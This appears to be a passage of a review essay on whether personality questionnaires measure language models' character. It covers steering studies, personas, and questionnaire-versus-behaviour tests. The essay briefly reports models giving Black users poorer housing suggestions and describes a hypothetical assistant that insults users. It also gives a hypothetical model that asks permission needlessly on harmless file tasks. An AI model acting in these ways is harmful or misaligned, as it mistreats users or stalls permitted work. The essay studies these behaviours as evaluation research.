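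In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) searched more widely for the best layer and strength for steering in 14 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They derived each direction from 1,000 short first-person statements and increased the strength until the text stopped being fluent. They then scored replies to scenarios on a scale of 1 to 5. For each trait, they added the score for steering towards it to 6 minus the score for steering away from it. A model unaffected by steering would get 6, and the maximum is 10.

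The best steering method scored between 7.5 and 9.3, and beat an established prompting method in 11 of the 14 models. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had found that prompting worked better. Blas and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study's narrower range of strengths. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone in 13 models.

The results again differed between the questionnaire and the scenarios. The researchers tried six ways of calculating a direction, and one of them had the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons on the scenarios but only 47.3% on the questionnaire. Its effect on the scenarios usually peaked in the middle layers, while its effect on the questionnaire showed no clear pattern across layers. If a single internal quantity controlled both self-description and conduct, the same method and layers should work best for both.

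As steering towards one trait grew stronger, that trait usually rose or fell in nearly a straight line, and the other traits often changed with it. The average absolute correlation between the target and the other traits was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. These figures measure how regular the side effects were, not how large. The side effects only partly resembled the human pattern. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together as expected in ten models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness moved in opposite directions as expected in only one.

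A steered model has no description to read, so agreement between its questionnaire answers and its text is harder to explain as reading comprehension. But the direction came from self-descriptions that Blas and colleagues placed after the request "Tell me about yourself." They also made every reply in the scenarios begin with "I would". The direction might therefore mainly represent talking about oneself as an extravert, and have less effect on how the model explains a tax form.

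### What would count as evidence about the default?

In all these experiments, the researcher creates the differences between respondents. Each respondent gets the same description or intervention for both the questionnaire and the text, and both measurements change as a result. This shows that a model can enact an assigned trait consistently, which is what someone building a tutor or a simulated patient needs to know, but not that the model has a corresponding trait when nobody assigns one. Similarly, an actor who can play both a miser and a philanthropist reveals little about their own generosity.

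The most direct test would be whether the questionnaire scores of many models without personas predict how those models treat users, as rated by people who know neither the scores nor which model they are rating. Contreras tried this with 25 models and found an average correlation of 0.09.

Personas could still help by putting questionnaire scores and free text on a common scale, which would allow a test within a single model. A researcher could collect questionnaire scores and ordinary replies from one model at nine assigned levels of extraversion, and then with no persona (the default). If the default replies resemble those of level 6, the default questionnaire score should also be close to that of level 6. The ADHD study did not set out to run such a test, but its results amount to one, and the default questionnaire score did not match the default replies.

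Fine-tuning offers another test, because a fine-tuned model keeps its new manner without instruction. Banayeeanzade and colleagues drew their material on personality from statements that express or reject a trait. These are much like questionnaire items, so it is unsurprising that the questionnaire scores changed most. It would be more informative to train a model only on warm replies to users, with no statements about itself, and then give it an agreeableness questionnaire. A higher score would suggest that changing a model's behaviour also changes how it describes itself. Training another model only on warm self-descriptions and then rating its replies to users would show whether self-description also affects behaviour.

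## What would a stable profile show about a model's character?

Suppose Model M's agreeableness score stays at 4.75 when the questionnaire is repeated, paraphrased, given new answer labels and translated into Chinese. A reviewer might write that Model M is agreeable, a buyer might conclude that it is more agreeable than Model N, and its developer might claim that the next version has kept its character. Each of these claims infers something different from the score and needs its own evidence.

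### Four claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed besides repeatable scores |
|---|---|
| "This model is agreeable" | Agreement between the questionnaire and conduct in many situations, plus scalar invariance with people if the standard is human |
| "Model A is more cautious than model B" | Scalar invariance between models, and the same order in behaviour |
| "The new version has kept the old one's character" | Similar behaviour from both versions under the same conditions, within a margin set in advance |
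| "This model will act honestly in new situations" | Correct predictions for kinds of situation that the first tests left out |

A score of 4.75 is high by human standards only if people and models with the same trait level give the same answers. A reviewer can avoid the comparison with people by describing the model's behaviour directly, as in "It replied politely to 95% of rude messages", but still has to choose a fair range of messages.

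Finding no significant difference between two versions of a model doesn't show that they have the same character, because a small enough test will miss the difference between almost any two models. Suppose a developer decides in advance that the rate at which its assistant corrects users' mistakes may change by up to 5 percentage points. The old version corrects 80% of mistakes and the new one 78%. If the 95% interval for the change runs from −6 to +2 points, the developer has not shown that the versions are alike, because the interval includes drops of more than 5 points. With about four times as many conversations, the interval might run from −4 to 0, which would support the claim that they are alike.

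A shared developer and product name are weak evidence of a shared character. Among the nine models Shao and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had the most similar profiles, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite differed clearly on conscientiousness and emotional stability. Flash also left 17% of items unanswered, compared with 2% for Flash-Lite. These are sibling models rather than successive versions, so the results show only that one developer's models can differ this much.

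Honesty in new situations is the hardest of the four claims to support. If a model gives no dishonest reply in 300 independent test situations, the upper 95% limit on its rate of dishonesty is about 3/300, or 1%. That still allows 10,000 dishonest replies in a million similar situations, and the limit doesn't apply to situations of another kind. A tester could use models' replies to tax questions and customer complaints to predict which models will lie in sales negotiations, where lying might be to their advantage, and then check the prediction. A questionnaire on honesty would be useful if it made that prediction more accurate.

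### Is model A more cautious than model B?

In a hypothetical case, a company is choosing between two models, A and B, for an assistant to manage its files. On a caution questionnaire with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, A scores 4.4 and B scores 3.6. Both scores change by only about 0.1 between runs, so chance does not explain the gap of 0.8.

Response bias does not explain the gap between A and B either. A averages 4.8 on the forward-keyed items and 2.0 on the reverse-keyed ones before reverse-scoring, and B averages 3.4 and 2.2. The equations of Meyer and colleagues give A a trait estimate of 4.4 and a bias of +0.4, and B 3.6 and −0.2. The gap is 0.8 after removing the bias, compared with 1.4 on the forward-keyed items alone. It also stays between 0.6 and 0.9 when the company changes the wording and the answer labels.

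The company now knows that A describes itself as more cautious. It can conclude that A *is* more cautious only if it assumes that two equally cautious models would give the same answers. That assumption would be false if A's developer had trained it to describe itself in careful language. Two models are too few to test the assumption with factor analysis.

The company therefore gives each model 200 tasks in which an ambiguous instruction could lead it to delete files permanently. A asks the user before deleting anything in 120 tasks (60%), and B asks in 150 (75%). The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24, so B is more careful on these tasks despite its lower questionnaire score. Contreras found the same kind of mismatch for guardedness in real models.

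Another 200 tasks involve no danger, such as renaming a spare copy. A asks for permission in 10% of them and B in 70%. So B asks almost regardless of the risk, whereas A adjusts to it. B is more cautious if "cautious" means rarely deleting files without permission, but A is more cautious if it means taking more care when the risk is greater.

A company that mainly fears losing files might choose B and accept the interruptions. It would still need other tasks to learn how cautiously either model advises people on medicines.

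### Is a trait a cause or a summary?

People often use a trait to explain behaviour, as in "it apologised because it is agreeable". Whether a questionnaire score can support such an explanation depends on what a latent variable is. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, contrast two kinds of statistical model. In a reflective model, the trait comes first and the answers depend on it, as in the common factor model. A formative model reverses the direction:

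W = *w*₁X₁ + *w*₂X₂ + … + *wₖ*X*ₖ* + ζ

Here W is a weighted summary of the measurements X, and ζ is the part of W that X leaves out. The usual example is socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status, but a higher status on this measure does not cause the pay rise.

Borsboom and colleagues argue that the common factor model makes sense only to a realist, someone who believes that the trait exists independently of the test. A tester who concludes that John is more intelligent than Jane can be wrong only if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. If a trait were just a score, every new set of items would measure a new trait.

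Model M's agreeableness score fell from 4.75 to 3.5 on the paraphrased items. A realist would say that at least one score was wrong. Someone who treats the trait as a summary could accept both, because they summarise different answers. But a summary of questionnaire answers is not by itself a reason to expect a kind reply about the leftover paint.

A good statistical fit does not show which of these views is right. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a researcher scored people's coin tosses as test answers. A standard latent variable model fitted the data perfectly, although no ability determined the results. They also note that a model with five continuous factors implies the same covariances as one that sorts people into six types. So finding five clean factors in language models' answers would not prove that five traits produced them.

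Psychologists still disagree about whether personality traits cause people's behaviour. An essay in Spiegeloog, a psychology magazine in Amsterdam, doubts that personality causes people's answers. Replication Index's *Personometrics* (2025) defends the realist view that traits are causes and accuses Borsboom of ignoring decades of evidence. It cites twin studies, which suggest that some internal causes of behaviour are heritable, and evidence that people behave consistently across situations. Researchers can look for such consistency in language models too, by observing them on many kinds of task.

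Even if traits are real, according to Borsboom and colleagues, an analysis of differences between respondents can support causal claims only about those differences, such as "more agreeable models give kinder answers because they are more agreeable". It can't show that agreeableness caused one of Model M's answers, because Model M has only one trait level in the analysis and a constant can't explain variation.

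They contrast intelligence with height. Einstein in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person, so a difference in height has the same effect within one person as it does between people. Nobody knows how to change a person's intelligence in the same way.

Researchers could try this with models by using activation steering. They could steer Model M towards agreeableness until its score rose by one point, then compare its replies with those of an unsteered model that already had that score. If the replies matched across many tasks, agreeableness would behave more like height. The steering results of Blas and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they would match, because the methods and layers that most affected replies to scenarios often differed from those that most affected questionnaire answers.

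### What do researchers think the scores describe?

In *AI Psychometrics*, Max Pellert and colleagues treat models' traits as a metaphor useful for diagnosis. Training text contains traces of its writers' personalities, values and prejudices, and they argue that a model inevitably picks these up. A questionnaire could then reveal an undesirable tendency before an employer uses the model to screen job applications. They prefer to say models "mimic" psychological characteristics, and warn against taking the comparison with people too far, because a model's traits rest on language alone.

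A diagnostic test has to predict the problem it is meant to detect. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how models' traits affect their behaviour in practical tasks. They suggest studying, for example, whether a risk-averse profile makes a model less likely to consult unreliable sources. Their demonstrations provide little direct evidence about current assistants because they used small language models such as RoBERTa, which estimated how well each answer option followed from an item. Most later comparisons of questionnaires with behaviour have been discouraging.

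Shao and colleagues make the more limited claim that models show "behavioural signatures", meaning reproducible patterns of answers that distinguish one model from another, and say that these are not evidence of inner psychological states. They attribute the desirable profile that most models share to training and developers' policies. Fedorinina and colleagues likewise use "psychological profile" only as shorthand for regularities in questionnaire answers. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* recommends using such tests to describe how a model responds under stated prompting conditions, without assuming that it has human traits.

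The evidence supports this position best, since classifiers can often identify a model from its answers. But identifying a model doesn't reveal its character, just as a fingerprint identifies a person without revealing their temper. Shao and colleagues concede that they need broader tests to learn when a signature predicts what a model does outside a questionnaire. Until then, "response signature" would be a more accurate name.

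Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait. They compare it to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test developers calibrated the questionnaires on people, and the traits come from theories about human life, so either could fail to apply to models.

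Sühr and colleagues also object to studies that call a model human-like because its average scores resemble people's. Human averages on the BFI-2 lie between 2.89 and 3.66, and a program that always gives the same answer scores 3 on a balanced scale. A close match is therefore weak evidence of personality.

A model's questionnaire scores might still help predict its behaviour, even if they don't measure the personality traits they measure in people. Pellert and colleagues' diagnostic use of questionnaires is defensible, provided that researchers check the scores against models' behaviour and don't call them personality traits.

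Sühr and colleagues want researchers to start from the ways models actually differ. Some human characteristics, such as anxiety, may be meaningless for models, and some useful ones may have no human equivalent. However, new traits alone will not solve the problem. Contreras wrote his questionnaire about things assistants do, and its scores still mostly failed to predict how people rated the models' replies. Asking a model to describe itself may be a poor method whatever the trait.

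Zierahn and colleagues, who also ran the study of 244 models, approach the question through the definition of personality. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, they list six characteristics of a trait and review what studies of the Big Five have found about each in models:

| Characteristic of a trait | Their assessment for models |
|---|---|
| It is an internal factor | Mixed evidence, with many researchers doubtful |
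| It is stable over time | Too little evidence, and what exists conflicts |
| It is consistent across situations | Scores change with prompts, personas and conversation partners |
| It differs between individuals | Most models share one socially desirable profile |
| It influences behaviour | Mixed evidence |
| It summarises behaviour well | Human items and trait words suit models poorly |

They conclude that models fully meet none of the six criteria. For stability and influence on behaviour, though, their review shows missing or conflicting evidence rather than a clear failure. People's behaviour varies a lot between situations, so a model need not behave identically in all of them to meet the third criterion. The criteria require a trait both to cause behaviour and to summarise it, so someone who thinks human traits only summarise behaviour would reject part of the standard.

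Their conclusion concerns personality tests, and they leave open whether models have other kinds of stable characteristics. The candidates they name include how strictly a model follows instructions, its style and its ability to adapt. A questionnaire or task that measures them would have to pass the same checks, including repeat testing, consistency across situations and measurement invariance.

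### Can a model have a disposition that a questionnaire misses?

When a questionnaire fails an invariance test between people and models, the failure does not show either group's trait level. As Sühr and colleagues point out, the test may be flawed or the trait may work differently in models.

Suppose the BFI-2 fails such a test, and an assistant insults one in five users who make a spelling mistake, month after month. A safety assessor can still say that this assistant tends to be hostile to those users, because the evidence is the record of insults, which does not depend on the questionnaire.

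In Jung and colleagues' housing task, several models suggested poorer neighbourhoods to Black users than to white users, although the racism questionnaire did not usefully predict this. The models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested gave very consistent advice on dilemmas that divided people, even though the models' self-reports predicted that advice poorly. These regularities are dispositions that affect users, though they need not be personality traits.

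Behavioural tests can mislead too. The housing task measures knowledge as well as bias, so two models with the same bias could get different scores. An assessor could reduce this problem by first asking each model which neighbourhoods are poor, then comparing only the models that answer correctly.

### What does the profile belong to?

A claim about "the model" may refer to its weights (parameters), the assistant character that post-training gives it, a product built on it, or a single conversation. A product usually adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages) and may add tools, filters and a memory of earlier chats.

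| Subject of the claim | What a tester keeps the same | What a tester varies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The parameters | System prompts, personas, tasks |
| Assistant character | The post-trained weights, with no persona | Neutral instructions, tasks, wordings |
| Product | The weights, system prompt, tools and filters | Users and their requests |
| One conversation | The messages so far | The next message |

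The persona experiments showed that the same weights can produce many characters, so a single agreeableness score cannot describe them all. Zierahn and colleagues found that post-training shifts the scores, so the default profile describes the assistant character more than the weights.

An assistant's manner can change while the model's weights stay the same. If a shop adds "be brief and never apologise" to the system prompt, a warm assistant may become curt. A profile of the default assistant would still be accurate for that default, but not for the version the shop's customers use. A user can also change the manner within a conversation by asking for blunt criticism.

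Shao and colleagues describe the models they tested as deployed systems, but they accessed them through APIs and supplied only their own test instructions as the system message. Their profiles therefore describe the models under those instructions, and the same model may behave differently in a chat app. Pellert and colleagues excluded models such as GPT-4 partly because a provider can alter the output without telling researchers. They recommend testing fixed copies that researchers can run themselves, which makes a study repeatable but does not show the effect of what a provider adds to its product.

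How people describe a model can also affect who takes responsibility for it. Sühr and colleagues worry that companies could use talk of a model's personality to shift blame from themselves to the model. They cite a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old, in which Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe the character and behavior each company wants its models to have. Only tests of a released model can show whether the company has succeeded.

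A questionnaire would be a particularly weak test of this. If a developer trains a model on a text that describes it as honest, the model may learn to call itself honest even if its conduct doesn't change. An assessor could instead test each intended quality in specific situations. For honesty, the assessor could send the released product, with its usual system prompt, messages in which a user shares a hopeless business plan and asks for encouragement, then count how often it points out the flaws.
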